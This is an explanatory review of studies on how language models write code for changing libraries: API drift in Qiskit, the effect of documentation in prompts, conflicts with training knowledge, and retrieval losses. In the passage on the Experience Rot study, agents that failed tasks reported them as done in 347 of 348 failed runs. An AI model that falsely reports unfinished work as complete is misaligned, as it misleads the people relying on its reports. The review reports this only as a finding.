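Qiskit is a Python library for writing programs for quantum computers, and its interface changed heavily between 2023 and 2025. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, asked 17 models to complete 50 tasks for each of versions 0.43, 1.3 and 2.0, and ran every answer on all three versions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 72% of the time on version 0.43, 43% on 1.3 and 85% on 2.0. GPT-5.4 passed 69%, 27% and 70% of the time. Llama 3.3, whose training data ends in December 2023, fell from 35% on the oldest version to 13% on the newest. The tests check that the code runs and returns something, but not that it builds the right quantum circuit.

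Every answer was run on every version, so the results also show how closely models fitted their code to the version requested. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 67% of the time on the requested version, 66% on later versions and 60% on earlier ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 55%, 51% and 49%. Closely tailored code should have done clearly worse on the wrong versions, although some tasks have solutions that work in all three cases, which narrows the difference. Still, the results agree with the LibEvoBench finding, reached by a different method, that stating the version raised scores by a few points.

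Rasyidi and Faiz's main finding is that version 1.3 was much harder than the other two. The code that GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, wrote for 1.3 passed 25% of the time on 1.3 and 69% on 2.0. They take this as a sign that the model tends towards the newest style whatever the prompt requests.

The scoring may explain much of this. A program that runs correctly but triggers a deprecation warning counts as a failure, and such warnings were the most common failure for strong models, accounting for 284 of Claude Opus 4.7's 485 failures. Version 1.3 came late in the 1.x series, when the maintainers had marked many parts for removal but not yet removed them, so it is likely to trigger the most warnings. Code that passes on 2.0 can't depend on anything that 2.0 removed, so a warning from the same code on 1.3 is poor evidence that the model targeted the wrong version.

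Two other results support this. On tasks that run or simulate a circuit, the models' combined pass rate was 0.8% on 1.3, compared with 32% on 0.43 and 19% on 2.0. When GPT-5.4 got its failing code back with the error and notes on what had changed, it repaired all 26 failures on 2.0 but only 1 of 71 on 1.3. The failures on 2.0 were real breaks, while those on 1.3 were warnings that the code may have had little way to avoid.

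The same scoring choice also affects the results in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), which scored code that models had rewritten for a different set of library versions. The method that scored highest when only current functions counted got 50.0% under that rule, and 80.5% when deprecated functions that still ran also counted. The stricter score is more useful to a team that plans to upgrade soon, while the looser one is enough for a team that only needs the program to work today.

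### Outdated code that still runs

A call to a function that no longer exists crashes, so the programmer or agent knows where to look. A deprecated call produces a warning at most. When a model doesn't know a new function and uses a familiar one instead, there is no warning, because the library hasn't deprecated the familiar function. Tools that check code without running it will pass this code too, so an agent gets no hint that it should search for documentation.

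In one small experiment by Cipollone and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the 16,444 PyTorch calls again, this time with extended reasoning, a web search tool, and the required version stated in every prompt. It never used the search tool. It had little reason to, because the task was to complete one call and output nothing else, and the prompt often already included a description of the function. An agent working on a whole project, with instructions to check the installed version, might behave differently.

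With self-debugging, models that had missed a change often fixed it after seeing an error. One simple measure is therefore to have Python turn warnings into errors, so that a deprecated call stops the program where an agent will see it. This would probably have caught `bw`. It wouldn't catch older functions that still work without a warning, and on a version like Qiskit 1.3 it could stop programs that have nothing wrong with them.

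## How well can a model use a library when given its documentation?

Stating a library's version in the prompt did little for models because a version number, unlike documentation, contains none of the facts they lack. With the right pages in the prompt, small models solve most short tasks that depend on one unfamiliar function, but even much larger models fail most tasks that need six or seven functions together. The main experiments on this supply the correct pages directly (oracle documentation), so a bad search can't cause the failures.

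### Early results

*Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on VisProg, a library of 20 functions for working with images. A typical task was to answer a question about a photograph by writing a short program. The prompt presented the library in one of three ways: 20 worked examples (requests paired with programs), a written description of every function, or the functions' source code.

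GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, did about equally well with examples, descriptions and source code, scoring 51%, 52% and 49% on the question-answering tasks. The open models depended much more on the examples. Llama 2 scored 36% with examples, 25% with descriptions and 7% with source code, while StarCoder, which had been trained mostly on code, scored 33%, 5% and 27%. Patel and colleagues concluded that even smaller, open models could learn a new library from the prompt.

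They also checked whether the models already knew VisProg by replacing its function names with random strings. With examples, GPT-4's score fell only from 51% to 49%. With descriptions alone, GPT-3.5's score on another task, labelling objects in pictures, fell from 42% to 24%, so some of its original score probably came from memory of VisProg rather than from reading the descriptions.

The setting was favorable because the whole library fit in the prompt and the examples solved the same sort of request as the test tasks. In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues took programming-contest problems, which models can often solve with ordinary Python, and required the models to use particular functions defined in the prompt. Both GPT models solved fewer problems under this requirement. GPT-4 used the supplied functions in 83% to 90% of its answers, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 19% to 27%.

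### Tasks that need several functions

The oracle experiment in *To See is Not to Master* gave much lower scores. It used ndonnx and numba-cuda, two Python libraries first released in June 2024. The first is for building machine-learning models in ONNX, a standard exchange format, and the second is for running Python code on Nvidia graphics processors. Five experienced programmers wrote 356 tasks, leaving out any that a single obvious call would solve. The tasks need an average of 4.6 functions for ndonnx and 6.7 for numba-cuda. With oracle documentation, the prompt contained the signature and a description of every function the task needed, but no usage examples.

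The table shows pass@1 without and with this documentation.

| Model | ndonnx, without | ndonnx, with | numba-cuda, without | numba-cuda, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4% | 52.6% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0% | 48.6% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 37.9% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

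Documentation added 11 to 29 points on ndonnx but only 5 to 9 on numba-cuda. Scores without documentation are above zero partly because the tests check only the result, so code that bypasses the library can pass.

One likely reason for the difference between the libraries is that the models had already seen many of numba-cuda's functions in Numba, a much older library that had included the same kind of graphics-processor support for years before Nvidia moved it into a separate package. The models' errors fit this explanation. Without documentation, 26% of the three smallest models' calls to ndonnx named a function that doesn't exist, compared with 8% of their calls to numba-cuda. Documentation can supply the correct names, but the models needed that help less often with numba-cuda.

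With documentation, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, scored 15 points below a 7-billion-weight model on ndonnx. Something other than its ability to read documentation, perhaps the format of its answers, probably lowered its score, so its results are poor evidence about large models in general.

Two failures, both by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, show what can go wrong when the facts are in the prompt. One task was to multiply every element of an array by a number. The documentation covered `ndonnx.asarray`, which converts ordinary data into the library's own array type, and `ndonnx.multiply`, which requires at least one input of that type. The model wrote:

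`return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)`

The model assumed that `x` was already an ndonnx array and skipped the conversion, so the call crashed when the test passed in a different type. The mistake is understandable, since the request mentioned only "an array". The best clue that `x` had to be converted was that the prompt listed `asarray` among the functions the task needed.

The other task was to divide one array by another and put a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The documentation gave the signature `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)`, which picks from `a` where the condition is true and from `b` elsewhere. The model wrote:

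`zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)`

The call crashed because `a` and `b` were missing. On the next line the model called the same function correctly, with all three arguments. The model seems to have followed NumPy's usage in the faulty line, which is valid there because NumPy's `where` accepts a condition alone and returns the positions where it is true.

The documentation nearly eliminated calls to functions that don't exist. Across the three smallest models, these calls fell from 26% to under 2% on ndonnx and from 8% to 2% on numba-cuda. But the answers used only about half of the functions that the tasks were meant to need, which suggests that the models often left out a necessary step. Some tasks evidently have shorter solutions than their writers expected, though, since Qwen2.5-Coder passed 53% of the ndonnx tasks while using 47% of the listed functions.

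On numba-cuda, 64% of Qwen2.5-Coder's answers crashed even when the model was given documentation. Only about 5% of its library calls used a function that doesn't exist or didn't match the function's signature, which is too few to account for all those crashes. The other crashes presumably came from mistakes that a list of signatures doesn't help with, such as preparing the data incorrectly or calling functions in the wrong order.

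Showing the models more of the library didn't reliably help. When the researchers added the source code of the required functions, Qwen2.5-Coder's score stayed level on ndonnx and fell from 25% to 5% on numba-cuda, perhaps because the code distracted it from the task. Another run replaced the specifications with the four most similar programs from a pool that Qwen2.5-Coder had written and that had passed automatic checks. Compared with perfect specifications, this raised its score on numba-cuda to 31% but lowered it on ndonnx to 42%. This pattern would make sense if the models mostly lacked names and signatures on ndonnx, and mostly lacked information about how the pieces fit together on numba-cuda.

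### Comparing kinds of documentation

NovelAPIBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, separates the parts of a documentation page and tests each one. For each new or changed function, their program assembles four kinds of knowledge:

- the signature, meaning the full name and the parameters with their types, defaults and short explanations
- up to three usage examples, which GPT-5-mini writes from the official documentation and a program tries to run
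- a description of how the function behaves, typically about 290 words long
- the function's source code

GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 OpenAI model, then writes tasks that each leave out the part of a working program that calls the target function. The request never names the function. The table shows pass@1 for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| In the prompt | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 0.8% | 0.7% |
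| Behaviour description | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Signature | 43.0% | 57.6% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 79.7% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% | 82.9% |
| All four | 71.4% | 84.2% |

Examples were the most useful single item for all six models that Liu and colleagues tested. Once a prompt had both the signature and examples, adding the description and the source code made little difference.

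The 3.2% result for behaviour descriptions mostly reflects the experiment's design rather than how useful descriptions are. The function's name is in the signature, so a model given only the description usually lacked the name, and just 14% of its answers included a call to the right function. Adding the description to the signature raised the 7B model's result from 43.0% to 46.9%, so descriptions help a little once the model has the function's name.

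Giving the 7B model only the name wasn't enough either. It passed 20.4% of the tasks, and in 42% it still called something else or wrote the functionality by hand. Many of its other failures were calls with the wrong arguments, and most of these disappeared once the prompt listed the parameters.

The scores without documentation, in the first row of the table, are near zero because the three-attempt filter left only tasks that the model had already failed. Before filtering, the 7B model had solved 184 of 2,329 tasks (8%) in at least one of its three attempts. That rate is still poor, but it is a better measure of the model's prior knowledge of the libraries.

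Task selection also raised the scores with full documentation. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks that GPT-5-mini couldn't solve in three attempts with all four kinds of knowledge and the correct import line, which cut the 7B model's set from 2,145 tasks to 1,670. If the 7B model had failed every dropped task, its score with full documentation would have been about 56% instead of 71%. Some of those tasks were probably faulty, in which case dropping them was right. The ranking of the rows is more reliable than the scores themselves.

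### New functions and changed functions

Giving a model a function's signature helps more when the signature has changed than when the function is new. For new functions, adding the signature to the examples raised the 7B model's score only from 68.5% to 69.1%. For functions with a changed signature, it raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4%. All six models showed this difference.

An example gives a model most of what it needs to use a new function, because it shows the name, the import and a pattern to adapt. When a function has changed, the model often knows the pattern already and needs to learn what is different, which an example may not show. For instance, a function in the diffusers library used to take two arguments and return a NumPy array. A later release added a third parameter, `output_type`, which defaults to NumPy. One task asks for a PyTorch tensor, so the call must include `output_type='pt'`.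 An example that left the new parameter at its default would look the same as the old code, whereas the signature always lists the parameter.

How much documentation a model needs also depends on what it already knows about the library. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation*, questioned each model about a library, then added documentation only where the answers were weak. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reproduced 72 of the 76 paths that programs use to reach the library's data, so it needed to be given few names and signatures, while a larger Llama model needed many more. In a small trial on other libraries, documentation chosen this way raised scores by 12 to 44 points over a bare prompt in five of six combinations of library and model.

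### How close the example is to the answer

Examples help most when they resemble the task, and in several experiments they resembled it very closely. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-5-mini had written their tasks from the same examples that later appeared in the prompts, so they had it write new examples and reran the test. The 7B model's score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, which was still higher than the 44.5% it scored with signatures. For changed functions, however, the new examples did 8 points worse than signatures, which strengthens the case for including signatures of those functions.

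The same problem is more serious in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries, including Polars and Ibis, which handle tables of data. Each prompt contained a few lines of code and the output the missing call should produce. In one example, the code defines two arrays, `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4, 5, 6]`, and the model has to supply the call that gives `[5, 7, 9]`. The answer is `ivy.add(x, y)`, from Ivy, a library that provides a common interface to several machine-learning tools.

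With the right documentation page in the prompt, the average score of four models on Ibis rose from 19% to 74%. When Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the pages, removing the examples lowered scores the most. The best model's scores on the four libraries fell from 79–90% to 56–84%. Removing the description changed little, and removing the list of parameters raised scores slightly. But Chen and colleagues had built each task from the example on the function's own page, so the prompt usually contained the answer until they removed the example. They intended this as an upper limit, and it is weak evidence of how much an ordinary example helps.

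A fairer test used 133 Ivy functions whose pages had more than one example, so that the example in the prompt differed from the task. Documentation still helped a great deal, but four of the five models now did better with the example deleted. Deleting it raised a small DeepSeek model's score from 69% to 80% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's from 66% to 78%. The fifth model, a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length before answering, did slightly better with the example.

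The models copied too much from the examples they were given. In one task, the documentation page's only example called `ivy.conv1d_transpose` with the setting `'VALID'`, but the task needed `'SAME'`. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied `'VALID'`. It answered correctly when given four more examples, two with each setting.

These results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that examples help. Ivy's functions are designed to mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a model that knows either library can guess how an Ivy function works from its description and parameters. In that respect, Ivy is more like a changed version of a familiar library than a new one. Examples help most when a function resembles nothing the model has seen, and several varied examples are safer than one.

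Mistakes in examples also hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues put a wrong function name in the examples, GPT-4o-mini's scores on the less common libraries fell by 37% on average, compared with 3% when they put it in the surrounding text. Each prompt contained five pages found by search. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's scores fell by only 5% and 3%, respectively.

For some functions, no model wrote a correct call even with the answer in the prompt. The Polars function `ewm_std`, which computes a moving measure of spread, takes eight parameters. The example on its documentation page used the correct one, `com`, but Qwen2.5-Coder 32B chose another, and the other models also got the call wrong.

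### Why the two oracle experiments differ

*To See is Not to Master* concludes that seeing the documentation isn't enough, while in NovelAPIBench the same 7B model's score rose from almost nothing to 71%. Most of the gap comes from differences in the prompts. The prompts for ndonnx and numba-cuda contained signatures and descriptions. With just those two items, the 7B model scored 46.9% on NovelAPIBench, which is between its 52.6% on ndonnx and 25.0% on numba-cuda.

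Unlike NovelAPIBench, the ndonnx and numba-cuda tests accept solutions that bypass the library, so their scores include some tasks that the model solved without learning anything about it.

The number of functions per task probably explains the remaining difference in results. Each NovelAPIBench task gives the model documentation for one target function and the surrounding program, and the model writes the missing part. Documentation helps less as that part gets longer. With all four kinds of knowledge, the 7B model passed 86.0% of the easy tasks, where the missing part was typically 3 lines long, 66.9% of the medium ones (7 lines) and 44.4% of the hard ones (15 lines). The ndonnx and numba-cuda tasks require a whole function that combines several unfamiliar calls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NovelAPIBench doesn't test this.

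A model can be fairly good at using single functions from their documentation and still fail most realistic tasks, because errors compound when a task needs several functions. Suppose a model uses each documented function correctly 86% of the time, as on the easy tasks, and its errors are independent. It would complete about 50% of tasks that need 4.56 functions (0.86^4.56) and about 36% of those that need 6.73. The 7B model actually scored 53% and 25%. The calculation is crude, since errors cluster on hard tasks and the easy tasks came with examples.

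### Larger and newer models

None of these oracle experiments included a model released in 2026. Among the models tested, larger ones did better up to a point. With all four kinds of knowledge, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 71.4% at 7 billion weights, 84.2% at 14 billion and 84.8% at 32 billion. This levelling off may not reflect a limit of the models, because NovelAPIBench's checks can reject valid alternatives and some of its requests are hard to interpret.

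The results from using GPT-5-mini as a filter give a rough idea of how a somewhat newer model does. With the full documentation, the import line and three attempts, it solved 78% of the tasks that the 7B model had failed unaided. It used little reasoning, and it may have failed some of the remaining 22% because the tasks themselves were flawed.

GPT-4.1 succeeded every time when given the docstrings of ParShift and pyclugen, and GPT-5.4 repaired its Qiskit 2.0 code, though the Qiskit test was easier because the model also saw error messages. These results suggest that the low scores on ndonnx and numba-cuda would rise with current models, but not by how much.

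Repeating the ndonnx experiment on today's models wouldn't settle this, because they may have learned the library in training. A clean test would need a library only a few months old, or a private one, and tasks that combine several of its functions.

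## Which does a model follow when documentation contradicts its training?

Models mostly follow the documentation. In the main study of this question, eleven small or older models adopted a library change in about nine out of ten answers when the prompt contained the full documentation. Many of those answers crashed, but habits from training explain only some of the crashes. The best models of 2025 lost little performance when following rules that contradicted their training, at least on short programs.

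### A well-practised wrong answer

When a function has changed, the documentation in the prompt has to outweigh an old call that the model may have seen in thousands of files. Researchers call this clash between the prompt and what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge) a context-memory conflict. There is little conflict when a function is new, because the model hasn't learned an earlier way to call it.

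The better a model knows an answer, the harder it is to get the model to accept a different one from the prompt. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) put false statements into the prompts of three small Llama 3 models. The largest, with 8 billion weights, accepted a false capital city in fewer than 1% of its answers, but a false Olympic champion in 77%.

The researchers then ran the same test with code. After a model had solved a short Python exercise, a new prompt repeated the exercise and added that Python had removed or renamed a function the model had used. All three models usually kept using the old function. The two larger models followed the notice more often than the smallest, but the largest often used both the old and the new function in one answer. Ignoring the notices was somewhat reasonable, since they were false and Python rarely drops basic functions.

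Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found something similar outside code. They asked three models about documents that give ordinary words special meanings, including real commercial contracts. Familiar words with redefined meanings caused the most errors, and in the contracts, adding the definition to the prompt fixed only about half of the errors.

### 270 real library changes

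Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested the conflict with changes that library maintainers had actually made. They collected 270 of them from the release notes of eight Python libraries, using only versions released after December 2023, when the models' training data had already ended. The changes fall into three groups:

- 45 deprecations, where the maintainers removed or deprecated a function and recommended another. For example, SciPy dropped `scipy.histogram` in favour of `numpy.histogram`.
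- 128 modifications, where a function's name, parameters or return type changed.
- 97 additions, where the function was new.

Ten of the eleven models were open, had 1.3 to 34 billion weights, and came from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The other was GPT-4o mini. Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the changed function. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's documentation.

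Ashik and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge whether the code adopted the change at least in part, and it agreed with human judges on 91.4% of 1,000 examples. The team then ran only the programs that had adopted the change, using the exact library version that introduced it.

With only the description, 74.64% of answers adopted the change and 42.55% of those ran, so about a third of all answers did both. With the documentation as well, the rates were 92.87% and 66.36%, so about three fifths of all answers did both. Even these figures may overstate the models' success, because nobody checked the programs' output and each model chose its own example.

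The table shows averages over the eleven models. The last two columns add instructions to reason first and to check the code afterwards.

| Kind of change | Description: adopted | Of those, ran | Documentation: adopted | Of those, ran | Documentation and checking: adopted | Of those, ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 59% | 46% | 95% | 77% | 99% | 79% |
| Modification | 77% | 44% | 87% | 58% | 88% | 68% |
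| Addition | 88% | 38% | 97% | 64% | 98% | 75% |

### How much of the failure is old habit?

Modifications had the worst results once the models had documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function creates a stronger conflict than a new function does. But the gap was small, with 58% of the programs for modifications running on average, compared with 64% for additions. More than a third of the programs crashed even for additions, where the models usually had no old habit to override.

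The average combines two opposite patterns, though. The four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models did worse on additions, where 44% of their programs ran, than on modifications, where 57% did. For the other seven models, the figures were 75% for additions and 59% for modifications, as one would expect if training interferes with following the documentation. One of the seven, CodeLlama-13B, scored only 14% on modifications, and without it the gap narrows to 9 points.

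A simple explanation based on memory doesn't fit deprecations either. The models did best on them, even though deprecations require abandoning a function learned in training. Ashik and colleagues point out that the models had often learned the recommended replacement too, so they only had to switch from one familiar function to another. With the description alone, deprecations had the lowest adoption rate, at 59%, and documentation raised it to 95%.

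Newly added functions aren't a perfect control, because a new function can resemble an old one. For example, NumPy 2.0 introduced `numpy.unique_values`. When GPT-4o mini was asked to demonstrate it with the documentation in the prompt, the model called the much older `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

The errors show the conflict more directly. Ashik and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort the failures that remained in the best set-up, which combined documentation, reasoning and self-checking. In 195 of the 2,970 answers, the code hadn't adopted the change at all. The change was a modification in 173 of these, and the two smallest models produced 79 of the 173.

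- In 42.1% of the 195, the model left out what the change required. With modifications, this usually meant calling the right function without the changed parameter. That may be habit, since the old call had no such parameter, or the model may simply have picked an example that didn't need it.
- In 16.4%, the model used only the old API. This is the clearest sign that memory won.
- In 12.3%, it mixed the old and the new, which suggests that the documentation got through but didn't displace the habit.

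The last two groups together make up about 2% of all answers, so outright relapses were rare. When models failed to adopt an added function, they invented a different one 63% of the time and left the new one out 37% of the time. Invention suggests that the model hasn't taken in the documentation, and an added function has no older call to relapse to.

Crashes were much more common, with 781 answers in which the model adopted the change but the program failed. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16%. The wrong parameters could be from an old signature or invented, and the categories don't separate the two. Another 47.9% of the failures were unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and similar slips. The study shows that documentation isn't enough for these models, but outdated knowledge from training accounts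 for less of the shortfall than the study's title suggests.

The 9-point gap suggests that changed functions cause some extra trouble, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that signatures help more with changed functions than with new ones.

### Checking the code afterwards

Telling the model to reason through the documentation before writing code raised the share of adopting programs that ran only slightly, from 66.4% to 67.9%. Telling it to check the finished code raised the share to 73.9%. The model had to confirm that the deprecated function didn't appear, that the replacement had all its required parameters, that no arguments were invented, and that the code was valid Python, and it had to write the code again if any check failed. Ashik and colleagues report the combined gain as a relative increase of 11.33%, which is 7.5 percentage points.

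Modifications gained 10 points and additions 11, although the checklist looks designed to catch old habits and so should have helped most with modifications. Nearly all of the gain on additions came from the four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which rose from 44% to 71%, and nearly half of the gain on modifications came from CodeLlama-13B, which rose from 14% to 64%. Self-checking seems to help models that make many avoidable mistakes, whatever the cause. It takes little effort and is worth doing, but the study is weak evidence that it resolves conflicts between the prompt and what the model learned in training.

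The prompt also told the models to output only the final code, so a model that doesn't write out its reasoning had little opportunity to check anything. For such a model, the checklist may have worked mainly as a reminder.

### Larger models

All the models in that study are small or old. The cleanest test of stronger models uses a task unrelated to libraries. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. In another, the rules defined symbols from an ancient alphabet that replaced the familiar ones. Both versions require the model to read the rules, but only the swapped rules contradict what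 it learned in training.

The table shows the share of short, human-written programs that four of the models got right under one of the study's two rule formats.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

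The first three models did much worse with swapped symbols than with new ones, which a conflict with memory would explain. The gap was smaller for better models and disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on very long, machine-generated programs, even Gemini solved only 26% with swapped symbols and 49% with new ones, compared with 69% under the usual meanings. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 29% to 75% under the usual meanings but left it near zero under the swap.

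The same group later found the opposite order in small open models. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a program would run or which of five errors it contained. New symbols lowered accuracy by a median of 32 points, and swapped ones by 19. However, only one of the five errors, division by zero, directly involves a swapped symbol, so a model that ignored the swap could still get most programs right. The three strongest models fell from 97–99% to 71–81% under the swap, about what they would score if they missed only the cases that depended on it. The result is therefore weak evidence against a conflict with memory.

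*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes an experiment that swapped two of Python's built-in functions, in which larger models wrote working code less often than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already shown that, on other tasks, such declines could reverse in still larger models, and that a single worked example in the prompt made the decline level off or reverse.

Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) tested Gemini models on 117 requests for code that calls the company's Gemini service. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 6.8% of the requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. When given a short guide to the current libraries, with sample code and links to the documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.6%, according to Google, while the older 2.5 models improved much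 less. The test doesn't check whether the code works, but it does measure whether a model follows the guide instead of falling back on the old libraries it learned in training.

### What makes a model trust the prompt

An explicit instruction may help. Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js, gave coding agents an index of the framework's documentation and a line telling them to prefer it to their training. According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the pass rate on a set of Next.js tasks rose from 53% to 100%. Vercel added the index and the instruction together, so the instruction's share of the gain is unknown. Next.js now adds a notice for agents to its projects, headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know". In Next.js's results from November 2026, which allowed four attempts per task, the five newest agents to score 100% did so even without the bundled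 documentation. Those tasks can therefore no longer show whether the notice helps these agents.

Old calls elsewhere in the prompt are a bigger danger for current models. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six 2026 models as agents that used a calendar, a task list and a mail client. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from `attendees` to `guests`. With complete documentation available, agents starting fresh succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks. Agents that had completed a similar task on the other version earlier in the same conversation succeeded in 26% to 49%. They often repeated their earlier call even when the tool's definition listed the new field, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they reported that the task was done.

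The models picked up this habit from the conversation, not from their weights, so the result is weak evidence about parametric knowledge. It fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models continue whatever style of call the surrounding code uses. Announcing the update barely helped. Telling the models to read the documentation helped only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Looking up the stored result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Unlike the checklist, the lookup compares the answer with what actually happened.

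Developers can also train a model to use the update notes in its prompt, as *ReCode* (2025) does, or to unlearn the old API.

Greater trust in the prompt makes a model more likely to err when the prompt is out of date. Many projects keep an instruction file for agents, which goes stale as the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) traces the problem partly to wording and delivery. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" describes how the code once looked but is worded as an order, and Claude Code presents such instructions to the model as overriding its default behaviour. The model sees the current code only when the agent opens a file. In one experiment in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, and in another they followed an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. In a third, the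 outdated line gave the wrong location for some code, but the agents had the right file open within two calls, and none of the 84 runs went to the old location.

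## What is lost when the documentation must be found first?

A small model solved 71.4% of the tasks in NovelAPIBench when the researchers put the right documentation in its prompt, but only 51.0% when a search program had to find it. About two thirds of that loss came from searches that missed the function the task needed, and the rest occurred even when the search found it. Agents can also fail before any search begins, because they often don't open documentation they already have. The best-known test of this, by Vercel, was small, but independent studies in 2026 found the same behavior.

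### How retrieval works

Retrieval avoids putting a library's whole manual in every prompt. Liu and colleagues used a common design with four steps:

1. The program splits the documentation into pieces of up to 512 words. Each piece repeats the last 64 words of the one before, so that a cut is less likely to separate a parameter from its explanation.
2. A small model converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
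3. The program converts the request and the surrounding code in the same way, and compares the result with every stored list.
4. The five pieces with the most similar lists go into the prompt, above the request.

Each search covered one field, such as deep learning or data science, with between 130 and 668 functions to choose from.

Early systems for code, such as DocPrompting (2022), searched with little more than the user's request. A request makes a weak query because someone who doesn't know a library seldom describes a function in the words of its manual. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe several later methods that tried to improve on this. RepoCoder has the model draft the code, then searches again using the draft. EVOR revises both the queries and the store of documents as it goes, and Repoformer decides whether to search at all. CAPIR,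 from 2024, has a model split the task into smaller steps and searches for each one, which suits tasks that need several functions. Liu and colleagues used none of these refinements, so their results show what a plain system loses.

### Where the points go

Liu and colleagues tested retrieval only with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The table shows the model's pass@1 on the same 1,670 tasks with supplied and retrieved documentation. The last column is the share of tasks where at least one of the five retrieved pieces came from the right function.

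| Kind of documentation | Supplied | Retrieved | Search found the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 43.0% | 25.6% | 62.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 26.1% | 58.0% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 44.8% | 77.9% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% | 49.4% | 76.6% |
| All four kinds | 71.4% | 51.0% | 77.4% |

Examples were also the easiest kind to find. Retrieved examples did about as well as a signature that the researchers supplied directly.

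With all four kinds, the search found the right function for 1,292 tasks and missed it for 378. Where the search succeeded, the model passed 65.3% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% of the same tasks when it got the right documentation directly. Where the search missed, it passed 1.9%, compared with 60.1%. Weighted by the number of tasks, the misses account for about 13 of the 20.4 points lost and the successful searches for about 7.

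The model scored near zero when the search missed the right documentation, partly because the benchmark kept only tasks that the model had already failed unaided. In ordinary work a model knows many of the functions it needs, so a miss would matter less. But searching can then make results worse, as when GPT-4o abandoned correct calls to common cloud functions after reading the wrong page.

Liu and colleagues also report a narrower comparison. On 960 tasks, the search found the function with each of four combinations of documentation, and retrieval still caused a loss of 6.4 points when the documentation was complete. Subtracting 6.4 from 20.4 gives 14 points, which is close to the loss from missed searches only by coincidence, because the two figures are averages over different tasks. The 960 are probably the tasks with the most distinctive descriptions, since the search succeeded every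 time. For the other 332 tasks where the search found the function using complete documentation, the loss works out to about 18 points.

Incomplete documentation may be one reason a model does worse even when the search has found the right function. A search counts as successful if it returns even one piece of that function's documentation, and the piece with the signature or the best example may not be among the five returned. The embedding model also reads only about the first 350 words of a piece, so a search may overlook a piece whose useful part comes late.

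Another possible cause is distraction. The other retrieved pieces of documentation usually describe other functions, and the request never names the function it needs, so the model has to choose. Supplied documentation covers only one function, which tells the model which to use. Some of the 20.4-point gap therefore comes from losing a hint that few real users could provide.

Distraction seems the more likely cause, at least for examples. On tasks where the search found the function, retrieval lowered scores by 4.2 points when the model got only signatures and by 13.2 when it got only examples. Examples are short, so the cuts should rarely damage them, but each piece from another function gives the model code it can copy. Chen and colleagues found that models copy settings from examples even when the task needs different ones. Still, Liu and colleagues did not test the two causes separately,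 and a current model may choose better among five functions than a small one from 2024.

### Context from an older version

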